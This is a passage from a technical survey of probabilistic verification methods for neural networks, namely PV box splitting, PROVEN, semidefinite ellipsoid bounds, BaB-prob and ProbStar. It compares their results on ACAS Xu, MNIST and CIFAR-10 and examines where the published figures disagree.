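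|---|---|---|
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over an hour |

PV solved the first seven versions, and none of those networks satisfied parity. All the inputs are discrete, so one could also run the network on every possible input. This was faster than PV with up to three facts and slower with four or more. Between four and seven facts, each additional fact multiplied the number of possible inputs by 5 to 18 but did not quite double PV's running time, because PV can decide many inputs with one proof.

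With four facts, PV took about as long on a network with one layer of 10,000 neurons, or with ten layers of ten, as on a network with ten neurons. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks advise an uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the network recommends the option with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time intervals until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

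Property 2 requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" does not get the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advice. Boetius and colleagues computed how often three of the networks violate this property when inputs are distributed uniformly over the range it covers. ProVe_SLR, a tool by Marzari and two co-authors, had already found the exact rates. It also splits the input space into boxes, but reports a result only when it has the exact rate.

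| Network | PV after 10 s | PV after 1 min | PV after 1 h | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All the exact rates lie within PV's bounds, which is a check on both programs. For many purposes, an upper bound of 3% after one minute is more useful than an exact answer from an overnight run. On 13 of the 36 networks to which the property applies, PV was also faster than the sampling method ε-ProVe and proved a tighter upper bound, whereas ε-ProVe's bound holds only with a stated confidence.

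Other properties are harder. After an hour, PV had only narrowed the violation rate to between 0 and 30% for property 7 on one network, and to between 0 and 15% for property 8 on another.

A second experiment measured how stable the advice is when the first two inputs vary by up to 5% of their range. For 25 reference situations, Boetius and colleagues bounded the probability of each of the five advisories to within 0.1 percentage points. These 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average and 209 seconds at most. SpaceScanner, an earlier tool by Converse and colleagues (2020), took 33 minutes on average for problems of this kind. It runs the network on concrete inputs and records which ReLUs are on, dividing the inputs into polytopes instead of boxes.

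The running times of SpaceScanner and ProVe_SLR come from their own papers and were measured on other computers. The comparison probably understates PV's speed, because Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a four-core processor from 2013 without a graphics card, while SpaceScanner had 46 processor threads and ProVe_SLR had a recent graphics card. However, SpaceScanner's times are also for different reference situations, since the original ones were not available. The factor of almost 100 is therefore only a rough guide.

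Oddly, "Clear of conflict" was the most likely advice around all 25 reference situations, with a probability of at least 62%, even though 20 of them had been chosen for other advice. Converse and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using 25 situations of their own. Boetius and colleagues say each sample is too small to settle the matter.

PV does not account for floating-point error, which could matter here. It uses PyTorch, which computes in single precision by default. Adding a million probabilities one by one in single precision can cause an error of up to about 0.06, far more than the gaps in the table. In double precision, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁰. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these limits, but a sound bound would have to allow for them.

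### Letting samples suggest the cuts

Halving cuts a box at its midpoint, wherever the boundary lies. If the threshold in the two-neuron example were 3.1, the best vertical cut would be at x₁ = 1.55, and repeated halving would approach it slowly. To find such cuts, Li and colleagues run the network on random points from an undecided box and tend to discard those whose outputs are far from the threshold. They then fit a regression tree to the rest, repeatedly choosing an input and a cutting point that make the outputs on each side as similar as possible, with a preference for cutting long edges. The tree has at most five levels of cuts, so it divides the box into up to 32 smaller boxes, and CROWN checks each one.

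The method uses samples only to choose where to split a box. It still relies on CROWN to decide each box's status, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make the bounds wrong.

Li and colleagues tested their regression trees on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the violation probability ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which follows the linear regions of a ReLU network, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds. The regression trees had the smaller gap on every network, but only because they proved more inputs safe. ProbStar gave a higher lower bound on eight of the nine networks, and neither method found any violation on the ninth. For network 1-6, ProbStar's lower bound was 0.28%, while the regression trees' was zero. ProbStar would therefore be the better choice here for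 proving that a network fails too often.

Network 1-6 also has the smallest gap and the shortest time of the nine. Li and colleagues used it to choose their settings from 250 combinations, so its result probably overstates how well the method performs.

The gaps are fairly wide because of the stopping rule. In the experiments, the algorithm stops working on any box with a probability below 0.00001, and ends once no box above that threshold is undecided. A gap of 0.076 therefore means that at least 7,600 boxes were left undecided. The truncation described in the first section adds less than 0.00001 to the gap.

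These figures are not comparable with PV's, because the input distributions differ. Li and colleagues also describe property 2 the other way round, with a violation when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This may be a slip in the description, because "clear of conflict" should usually have the lowest score when the intruder is so far away, yet all nine networks came out at least 91% safe.

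The paper compares its method with one it calls branch and bound, which it attributes to Boetius and colleagues. Branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. On versions of the networks with a smooth activation function, it left wider gaps and took longer than the paper's method. But it splits boxes along their longest edge, the rule that solved only eight of the 18 fairness problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about PV with its preferred rule.

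A harder test used two networks that control the landing of a rocket. Each has nine inputs, including position, speed and tilt, and five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Two properties require the controller to counteract a tilt to the left or right. The four gaps were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65, after 13 to 34 seconds. ProbStar's gaps were between 0.36 and 0.83, and it took several times as long. The regression trees did better, but a gap of 0.65 is too wide to show much about whether the rocket is safe. The algorithm stopped processing boxes with a probability below 0.001 in this test, and a smaller limit would narrow the gap but take more time.

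### Why each extra input makes the problem harder

Boxes far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs are decided early, so the undecided boxes are the ones that cover the boundary. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it with boxes of side h takes a number of boxes proportional to 1/hⁿ⁻¹. Their total probability is roughly proportional to h. Making the gap between the bounds ten times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five and 100 million times as many with nine.

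PV's results on ACAS Xu agree fairly well with this rule of thumb. With five inputs, the gap should shrink like the fourth root of the running time, so running for an hour instead of ten seconds, which is 360 times as long, should shrink it by a factor of 4.4. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.4 for network N₄,₃, 5.5 for N₅,₈ and 16 for N₄,₉, where the boundary may depend on fewer inputs or lie in a less probable region.

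Better cuts reduce the number of boxes but do not change how that number grows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has this problem in the worst case. However, the number of values that enter the network does not alone determine how many boxes are needed. MiniACSIncome encodes seven facts as 67 numbers, but most of these represent categories, and a few cuts determine all of their values.

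Images have no such structure, because their pixels can all vary independently. For the handwritten digits of an earlier section, cutting each pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. With fewer cuts, most pixels keep their full range, and the output bounds are usually too loose to decide anything if the noise is large. The leading worst-case verifiers instead split on the sign of a neuron's preactivation, which can be much more effective. Boetius and colleagues have not adopted this splitting because the resulting regions aren't boxes, and integrating a distribution over them takes a lot of computation.

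## Image classifiers under Gaussian noise: linear bounds and splitting on neurons

Images have too many pixels to split the input space into boxes, so PROVEN and BaB-prob use linear functions of the whole image. PROVEN takes the linear bounds from a worst-case verifier and computes the probability that random noise pushes them past the threshold. BaB-prob tightens these bounds by splitting on the signs of neurons. On images, BaB-prob decides many more cases than PROVEN or PV, but its published results hold only with some level of confidence because it estimates the probabilities of its regions by sampling.

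Both methods consider a network that classifies an image x₀ correctly before random noise changes the pixels. The margin g is the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class, and a violation occurs when g ≤ 0. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the sum of their violation probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of any misclassification.

### From linear bounds to a probability

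Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PROVEN*, start from a linear relaxation such as CROWN. It produces two linear functions of the input, one that lies below g and one that lies above it everywhere in a bounded set around x₀. A worst-case verifier finds the minimum of the lower function over this set. PROVEN instead treats the input as random. Whenever the lower function is positive, g is positive too, and whenever g is positive, so is the upper function. Therefore

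P(lower(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(upper(X) > 0).

The outer probabilities are much easier to find than the middle one, because they concern only a weighted sum of the inputs, aᵀX + d. If X is Gaussian with mean x₀ and covariance Σ, the sum is Gaussian with mean μ = aᵀx₀ + d and variance aᵀΣa, so it is positive with probability Φ(μ/√(aᵀΣa)). For a few independent inputs of another kind, one can compute the distribution of the sum by convolution. For many independent inputs with symmetric noise between −ε and ε, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

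P(lower(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖²)) if μ > 0,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. All of this takes little extra time because the worst-case verifier has already found a and d.

In the two-neuron example, truncating the inputs to the square of half-width 3 keeps 99.5% of the probability. The linear relaxation from the first section then gives the upper function x₁ + 6. This exceeds 3 everywhere inside the square, so the upper bound on the violation probability is 1. A smaller square gives tighter lines but leaves more probability outside. The best half-width, about 1.1, gives an upper bound of 0.524, only slightly better than the 0.534 from the worst-case proof with the same relaxation. The lower function, 2x₁, is more useful and gives a lower bound of 0.065 on the original square.

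PROVEN gains more when there are many inputs, because independent errors partly cancel. If the lower function gives the same weight a to each of 784 pixels, noise lowers the function by 784εa in the worst case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that noise lowers it by more than 120εa is at most 0.01%. If the function stayed the same as ε grew, the network could therefore tolerate 6.5 times as much noise. In practice, a larger ε also makes the relaxation looser, which removes much of this gain.

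### How much noise PROVEN can certify

Weng and colleagues searched for the largest noise radius ε at which PROVEN guarantees the margin with a given probability. They used networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet, scaled pixel values to between −0.5 and 0.5, and averaged the radii over 10 or 100 images.

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius for 99.99% | Radius for 5% |
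|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 0.2303 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 0.0737 |

The gain over the worst-case radius ranges from a factor of 3.5 to almost nothing, and it generally shrinks with depth. Weng and colleagues suspect that the linear bounds become looser in deeper networks. The last column supports this for the ReLU networks, where lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% hardly increases the radius. The relaxation therefore limits the result more than the noise does. In the first version of *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) also tried an older relaxation, Fast-Lin. On the four-layer MNIST network,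 PROVEN's gain was 2% with Fast-Lin and 34% with CROWN.

Their 99.99% confidence level means, in the terms used so far, that the probability of a violation is at most 0.01% for the stated noise. Oddly, they describe the noise in the experiment as limited to the worst-case radius, within which the worst-case proof already rules out any violation. The larger radii are informative only if the noise can reach them, as the formula assumes.

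Their treatment of Gaussian noise has a more serious problem. The linear bounds hold only inside the set the verifier considered, here a box with side 2ε. To keep 99.7% of the noise inside, Weng and colleagues set each pixel's standard deviation to at most ε/3. This works for a single pixel, but 784 independent pixels at ε/3 all stay within the box with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. A sound bound would have to count the other 88% as possible violations. Keeping 99.99% of such noise inside the box would require ε to be about 5.3 standard deviations instead of three. Weng and colleagues write the Gaussian formula with an "approximately equal" sign, and for independent pixels its result is only an estimate.

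### Quadratic constraints and ellipsoids

Fazlyab and colleagues look for a safe ellipsoid, such as the disc in the first section, that contains the input with high probability. For an input with n coordinates, mean μ and covariance Σ, the ellipsoid of radius r is the set where (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ r². If the input is Gaussian, the chi-squared distribution gives the probability that it lies in the ellipsoid. If only the mean and covariance are known, this probability is at least 1 − n/r².

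To prove the ellipsoid safe, Fazlyab and colleagues describe each ReLU y = max(0, z) by three conditions: y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. Together these allow only the correct value of y. For any two neurons, they add

(y₂ − y₁)² ≤ (y₂ − y₁)(z₂ − z₁),

which holds because a ReLU never decreases and never changes by more than its input does. Each condition involves only squares, products and linear terms. A solver then looks for weights with which the conditions add up to a proof of safety. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

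Quadratic constraints can be tighter than linear ones. For each ReLU in the two-neuron example, y² = zy implies (z − y)² = z² − y², so the squared output is at most the squared preactivation. On a disc of radius r, the squared preactivations add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 2r². Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 2r² have a sum of at most 2r, so the network's output is at most 2r, while a linear relaxation on the same disc gives only 2.41r. The quadratic bound is the exact maximum, so the looseness of the caps of 0.325 and 0.889 from the first section comes only from the disc's shape and the probability assigned to it.

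Using an ellipsoid loosens the bound much more in high dimensions than in low ones. For a linear network whose margin g must stay positive with probability 95%, the table shows how many standard deviations above zero the mean of g must be to meet this requirement, and how many it must be for the ellipsoid method to prove that the requirement is met.

| Inputs | Actually needed, Gaussian | Ellipsoid, Gaussian | Ellipsoid, mean and covariance only |
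|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 784 | 1.6 | 29 | 125 |

The difference arises because the ellipsoid must contain 95% of the noise in all directions, while only one direction affects the margin. For a linear function, Cantelli's inequality, which also uses only the mean and covariance, would require 4.4 standard deviations regardless of the number of inputs.

Solving the semidefinite program also takes a lot of computation and memory. A layer of 256 ReLUs has 32,640 pairs of neurons, each with its own weight in the program. Standard solvers typically store a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which takes about 8.5 gigabytes for these pairs alone. For 1,024 ReLUs, it would take over two terabytes. Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method on networks with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 10 to 50 neurons. They can process deeper networks one layer at a time, but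 only if no layer is wider than the one before it.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines PROVEN's linear bounds with branch and bound to decide whether a network satisfies its property with at least a required probability, such as 95%. A branch is a list of neurons with a chosen sign for each.

1. Start with one branch that fixes no signs.
2. Compute linear bounds on the output and on every preactivation, given the signs that the branch has fixed.
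3. Use them to bound the probability that the input has these signs and a safe output.
4. Add up the lower bounds of all branches, and do the same with the upper bounds. Stop if the totals settle the question.
5. Otherwise take the branch with the largest gap between its bounds, choose an unstable neuron, and make one branch where its preactivation is negative and one where it is not. Return to step 2 with both.

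A ReLU with a fixed sign is linear, so its relaxation introduces no further error. In the two-neuron example with the square of half-width 3, suppose that we split the first neuron. Where it is off, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 3. Where it is on, y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3. The upper bound on the violation probability falls from 1 to 0.68. Splitting the second neuron as well gives the four wedges of the first section, on each of which y is exactly linear. The violations inside the square have a total probability of 0.0763, and the square leaves out 0.0054, so

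0.0763 ≤ p ≤ 0.0817.

The true value is 0.0793. Only a larger square could narrow this range.

The third step requires two regions for each branch. The inner region contains the inputs for which the linear bounds prove that the output is safe and that every neuron has its chosen sign. The outer region contains the inputs for which the bounds do not rule out a safe output with those signs. Both are polytopes, because linear inequalities define them.

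To prove soundness, Wang and Tsiotras show that the target set of inputs contains the inner region and lies within the outer one. The proof goes layer by layer, since the bounds on a layer are valid only where the neurons of the earlier layers have their chosen signs. First-layer preactivations are linear functions of the input, so their bounds are exact. An input in the inner region therefore has the correct signs in the first layer, which makes the second-layer bounds valid for it, and so on up to the output. The same argument shows that the outer region contains every input in the target set. The two new branches in step 5 do not overlap and together cover the old one, so the totals over all branches bound the probability for the whole network.

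The algorithm is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer, because the number of neurons is finite. Once a branch has no unstable neurons, its two bounds are equal, so the totals eventually determine the answer. They do so even if the probability of safety exactly equals the required one, a case in which PV might never finish. The proof covers piecewise linear activation functions such as the ReLU. It gives no useful time limit, because a network with six layers of 256 neurons can have up to 2¹⁵³⁶ branches.

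### Which neuron to split

Fixing the sign of a neuron in a late layer may achieve little if the bounds on its preactivation are loose. The condition z ≥ 0 then becomes two different inequalities, one for the inner region and one for the outer. Wang and Tsiotras define a neuron's uncertainty level as the probability that the input falls where the neuron's linear lower bound is negative and its linear upper bound is positive. The uncertainty level is zero for neurons in the first layer.

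BaB-prob-ordered, the simpler of the two rules, always splits an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. The uncertainty level is then always zero, because no relaxation remains in the layers before it. This works well in fully connected networks. A convolutional network may have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, and many of them hardly affect the margin, so the rule can waste splits on them.

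The other rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, uses a score from worst-case verification that estimates how much splitting a neuron would tighten the lower bound on the output. It splits the neuron with the highest score among those whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. On convolutional networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than the ordered rule.

### Results on images and on ACAS Xu

Wang and Tsiotras trained their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and chose 30 correctly classified images for each. They added Gaussian noise and asked whether the correct class beats one randomly chosen wrong class with at least 95% probability. Each method had 120 seconds per problem, and a yes or a no counted as a solution. They also adapted problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

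| Problem set | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23 | 23 | 100 | 87 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7 | 7 | 57 | 20 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 32 channels | 784 | 23 | 0 | 53 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 33 |
| Language classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99 | 100 |
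| Control tasks (Cersyve) | 2–5 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 | 48 |

With its better rule, BaB-prob solved at least as many problems as PROVEN and PV on every image network, and more on nearly all of them. Even with that rule, it left two thirds of the problems unsolved on the largest CIFAR-10 convolutional network in the comparison (fourth row). On ACAS Xu, PV solved almost twice as many problems as BaB-prob.

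The average times help explain the difference. On the MNIST network with six layers of 256, PV took an average of 92 seconds per problem. The 23 unsolved problems, at 120 seconds each, account for all of that time, so PV solved the other seven almost at once. Splitting boxes for two minutes solved no further problems. On ACAS Xu, PV took an average of about 6.5 seconds on the problems it solved, so splitting probably helped there.

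Cutting a box narrows the range of only one pixel, whereas splitting on a neuron cuts the input space along a slanted plane that involves all the pixels. The number of splits needed depends on the number of unstable neurons, which is small when there is little noise. In an ACAS Xu network, a wide range of inputs can make many of the 300 neurons unstable, but cutting each of the five inputs once gives only 32 boxes, and each cut can stabilise many neurons. Factors other than input dimension also matter, since BaB-prob also did better than PV on the control tasks, which have two to five inputs.

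The comparison has some weaknesses. PV benefits from working on many boxes at once, but Wang and Tsiotras limited it to four at a time on the image networks and eight on most of the competition problems. They also wrote their own version of PROVEN, saying that its code is not public, although Weng and colleagues link to it in their paper.

The semidefinite method solved none of these problems. It used up the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and ran out of time on ACAS Xu and the language classifiers. Wang and Tsiotras also tried it without a time limit on 60 tiny random networks, half with five inputs and two layers of ten neurons. The correct answer was yes for 49 of them, but the semidefinite method answered no every time. It computes only a lower bound on the probability of safety, so this bound must have stayed below 95% whenever it answered no. PROVEN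 proved nine of the 49 and left the rest undecided, while PV and both versions of BaB-prob were right on all 60.

### The probability of a polytope

Polytopes lack the simple probability formula that boxes have. In a branch with k fixed signs, the algorithm must compute the probability that k + 1 correlated Gaussian variables all satisfy an inequality, which becomes slow to do accurately as k grows. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated every polytope probability from 100,000 random samples. Their soundness theorem assumes exact probabilities, so it does not cover the reported results.

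They use Bernstein's inequality to limit the chance of a wrong answer. If the estimated lower bound on the probability of safety exceeds 95% by m, the chance that the true lower bound is below 95% is at most

exp(−N m²/(2V + 2m/3)),

where N is 100,000 and V is the sum of q(1 − q) over the branches, with q the lower bound for each branch. With a single branch, an excess of 0.3 percentage points makes this chance less than 0.0001. With many small branches, V is close to 1 and the excess must be about 1.3 points, because the sampling errors of the branches add up.

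More than 99.5% of the solved problems reached a confidence of at least 99.99% by this formula, and Wang and Tsiotras counted the others as solved too. The formula needs the true values of q, but they used estimates. They also let the algorithm continue until the confidence was high enough, and the formula doesn't account for how repeated checking raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. These effects are probably small when the excess is large, but they make the stated confidence approximate.

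Truncating the noise distribution adds a smaller discrepancy. BaB-prob needs a bounded set of inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras truncated the Gaussian to a region that contains 99.7% of its probability. A probability of 95% under the truncated distribution guarantees only 94.7% under the original one.

Because BaB-prob relies on sampling anyway, it is unclear what it adds over running the network itself on random noisy images and counting the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, if at least 96% of 46,052 such images are safe, the true probability of safety is at least 95% with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob draws more than twice that many samples for a single polytope. Sampling methods such as CC-Cert (Pautov et al., 2022) also need no linear bounds. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage if it computed guaranteed bounds on its polytope probabilities, since its answers would then be sound. That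 is difficult in general, because even computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard. Methods that enumerate every linear region of a network need the same kind of probability.

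## Probabilistic stars: exact propagation one linear region at a time

BaB-prob stops splitting as soon as its bounds settle the question. ProbStar, which Hoang-Dung Tran and five co-authors introduced in 2023, keeps splitting until every ReLU has a fixed state. It therefore works through the network one linear region at a time and needs no relaxation. For an input with a truncated Gaussian distribution, the violation probability would be exact if the Gaussian could be integrated exactly over each region. In practice, the integration is numerical, and some of the published results contradict each other.

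### Stars and what a layer does to them

A star set describes a set of vectors by a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on m coefficients. It contains every vector

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for which Cα ≤ d.

The constraints define a polytope in coefficient space. The centre and basis vectors determine where each point of that polytope is mapped.

A probabilistic star also gives the coefficients a normal distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the star's probability as the probability that coefficients α drawn from this distribution satisfy Cα ≤ d. The simplest way to represent a network's input is to use the input variables themselves as the coefficients, with constraints that truncate them to a box.

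An affine layer Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvᵢ. The constraints and the distribution stay the same, so the probability of the star does too. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes, this takes less computation than mapping a polytope described by inequalities on x. In worst-case verification of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) settled all 45 with stars but timed out on most of them with ordinary polytopes.

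The method applies a ReLU layer one neuron at a time. The preactivation of neuron j is a linear function of α, and two linear programs find its smallest and largest values on the polytope. If the smallest value is at least zero, the star stays the same. If the largest value is at most zero, the j-th entry of the centre and of every basis vector becomes zero. Otherwise the star splits into two copies. One copy only gains the constraint that the preactivation is at least zero. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the j-th entries of its centre and basis vectors become zero.

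Each output star uses the same coefficients α as the original input star, so we can find all the violating inputs in that region. We add the violation as a constraint on the output star and put the remaining values of α into the input star. We can also check another property on the same output stars without running the network again.

### One region of the two-neuron example

Truncating the inputs to the square of half-width 3 gives an input star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints that keep α₁ and α₂ between −3 and 3. Both coefficients are standard normal.

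The first layer computes α₁ + α₂ and α₁ − α₂, so it changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons are unstable, and splitting on each gives four stars, one for each wedge of the plane. In the upper wedge, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the star gains the constraints α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. Because the second neuron is off, the second entry of each basis vector is set to zero, and both vectors become (1, 0). The output layer adds the two entries, so y = α₁ + α₂.

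A violation adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 3. What remains of the polytope is a triangle with corners (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (3, 3). For a given α₂ = s, the other coefficient runs from 3 − s to s, so the Gaussian mass of the triangle is the integral of

φ(s)(Φ(s) − Φ(3 − s))

from s = 1.5 to s = 3, which is 0.00766. The lower wedge contributes the same amount. In the right wedge, y = 2α₁ and the violating part has mass 0.06100, while the left wedge contributes nothing. The total is 0.0763, the same as the lower bound that splitting on neurons gave for this square.

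### Discarding improbable stars

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends stars to images, gives a worst case of order 2ᴺ stars for a ReLU layer with N values. Worst-case verifiers can avoid this growth by relaxing the ReLU instead of splitting. The usual relaxation for stars adds a coefficient that can take any value in a range. This coefficient has no probability distribution, so the probability of the resulting star is undefined.

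ProbStar's approximate mode instead discards any star whose probability is below a threshold θ, even in the middle of the network. The violation probability of the remaining stars is the lower bound, and adding the total probability of the discarded stars gives the upper bound.

These bounds are sound for the truncated input by the same argument as for boxes, with the discarded stars in place of the undecided boxes. They remain sound however early the method drops a star, because that star's probability includes the probability of all the stars that later splits would have produced from it.

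The gap is the discarded probability, and raising θ can only increase it. Each discarded star has probability below θ and would have led to at least one output star, so if the exact mode would end with N output stars, the gap is less than Nθ. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 with 376,352 stars, the number in one ACAS Xu test, θ would have to be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

In the two-neuron example, the gap grows in a single jump because all four wedges have the same probability, slightly under ¼ after truncation. Any threshold therefore discards either none of them or all of them. If we halve the standard deviation of x₂ and ignore truncation, the upper and lower wedges each have probability 0.148 and the other two each have 0.352. A threshold of 0.2 then discards the upper and lower wedges and gives bounds of 0.067 and 0.362. The discarded wedges hold 30% of the input probability but only about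 0.0001 of the violation probability. ProbStar discards them because they are improbable, regardless of how likely they are to contain violations.

### ACAS Xu with StarV

StarV is the Python tool that implements ProbStar. It reads PyTorch and ONNX networks and also does worst-case verification with stars, including for large image classifiers. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues report bounds for 90 ACAS Xu queries. These took about 24 hours in total on 16 cores, with single queries taking between five seconds and two hours. They give details for three networks, each with the exact mode (θ = 0) and with θ = 0.00001. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" as advice when the intruder is straight ahead.

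| Property, network | θ | Output stars | Unsafe stars | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 1-6 | 0 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 0.00000907 | 0.00000907 | 1,287 s |
| 2, network 1-6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 0.00000388 | 0.0538 | 228 s |
| 3, network 1-7 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 7.5 s |
| 3, network 1-7 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 | 0.985307 | 6.6 s |
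| 4, network 1-9 | 0 | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 7.2 s |
| 4, network 1-9 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 | 5.4 s |

Even the largest count is tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. On network 1-6, discarding stars made the computation 5.6 times faster, but the upper bound rose to almost 6,000 times the exact result. The method must have discarded at least 5,383 stars to lose that much probability. On network 1-9, the 329 stars missing from the output had so little probability that the bounds agree to six decimals. The approximate mode saved little time on networks 1-7 and 1-9, where the exact mode produced at most 500 output stars. It also has to compute the probability of stars inside the network, which Tran and colleagues say can take a lot of computation.

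NNV, which also searches for all violating inputs, took 13,740 seconds on network 1-6. The worst-case tool nnenum took 1.6 seconds because it could stop at the first violation.

The approximate mode's running time depends on the computer and on how well the work is parallelized. Parallelizing is easy in principle because stars do not interact. Li and colleagues report that ProbStar takes between 22 and 112 minutes per network on nine ACAS Xu networks without parallel computing. Their parallel times are shorter by a factor of 8.996 on all nine. Separate measurements would be unlikely to give the same ratio every time, so one set was probably calculated from the other.

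### Results that do not fit together

Two of StarV's numbers cannot be right as printed if the same input distribution applies throughout.

For network 1-7, the approximate mode returned an upper bound of 0.985307, but the bound should have been at least 0.986574, the violation probability from the exact mode. Every output star in the exact mode is unsafe, so that figure is also the probability of the whole input set. The approximate mode's surviving and discarded stars should together account for the whole input set, but 0.0013 of the probability is missing. Either the integration was inaccurate or the program failed to count some discarded stars.

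The other is the result for network 1-6. Tran and colleagues also ran each network on ten million random inputs, which took 223 seconds for this one. They found four violations, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. At the exact mode's probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, there should have been about 91. Four violations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes even the approximate mode's lower bound.

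Small integration errors could explain this. The 80,621 unsafe stars have an average probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an average error of about that size per star would account for the whole difference. The samples could also have come from a slightly different distribution. Tran and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. They argue that sampling needs many samples and may run out of memory when violations are rare, although a program that only counts violations doesn't need to store its samples.

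Li and colleagues ran ProbStar on network 1-6 and got a third answer, a lower bound of 0.28% on the violation probability, which is about 310 times StarV's exact figure. Neither program is necessarily wrong, because the input distributions may differ and Li and colleagues describe property 2 the opposite way.

### What happens outside the truncated set

StarV's input probability for properties 2 and 3 is 0.986574, or 0.9973⁵, which suggests that Tran and colleagues truncated each of the five inputs at three standard deviations from the mean. For property 4, it is 0.9973⁴, as expected if one input is fixed.

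The upper bounds in the table leave out the probability beyond these limits, but StarV also prints a range that includes it. For network 1-6, this range runs from 0.0000091 to 0.0134, a factor of about 1,500, even though the exact mode left nothing undecided inside the input set. Cutting the inputs at five standard deviations would reduce the outside probability to about 0.000003, but the larger set would probably cross more linear regions and produce more stars.

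If the inputs cannot leave the set, the probability outside it is irrelevant, and one should divide the result by 0.986574. Network 1-7 then violates property 3 with probability 1, which matches the sampling result.

### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

NNV, the MATLAB tool for worst-case verification with stars, has had a probabilistic mode since version 3. This mode, which has little in common with ProbStar, uses conformal inference, a statistical method that turns errors measured on a sample into a guarantee about new cases (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, *NNV3*, 2026).

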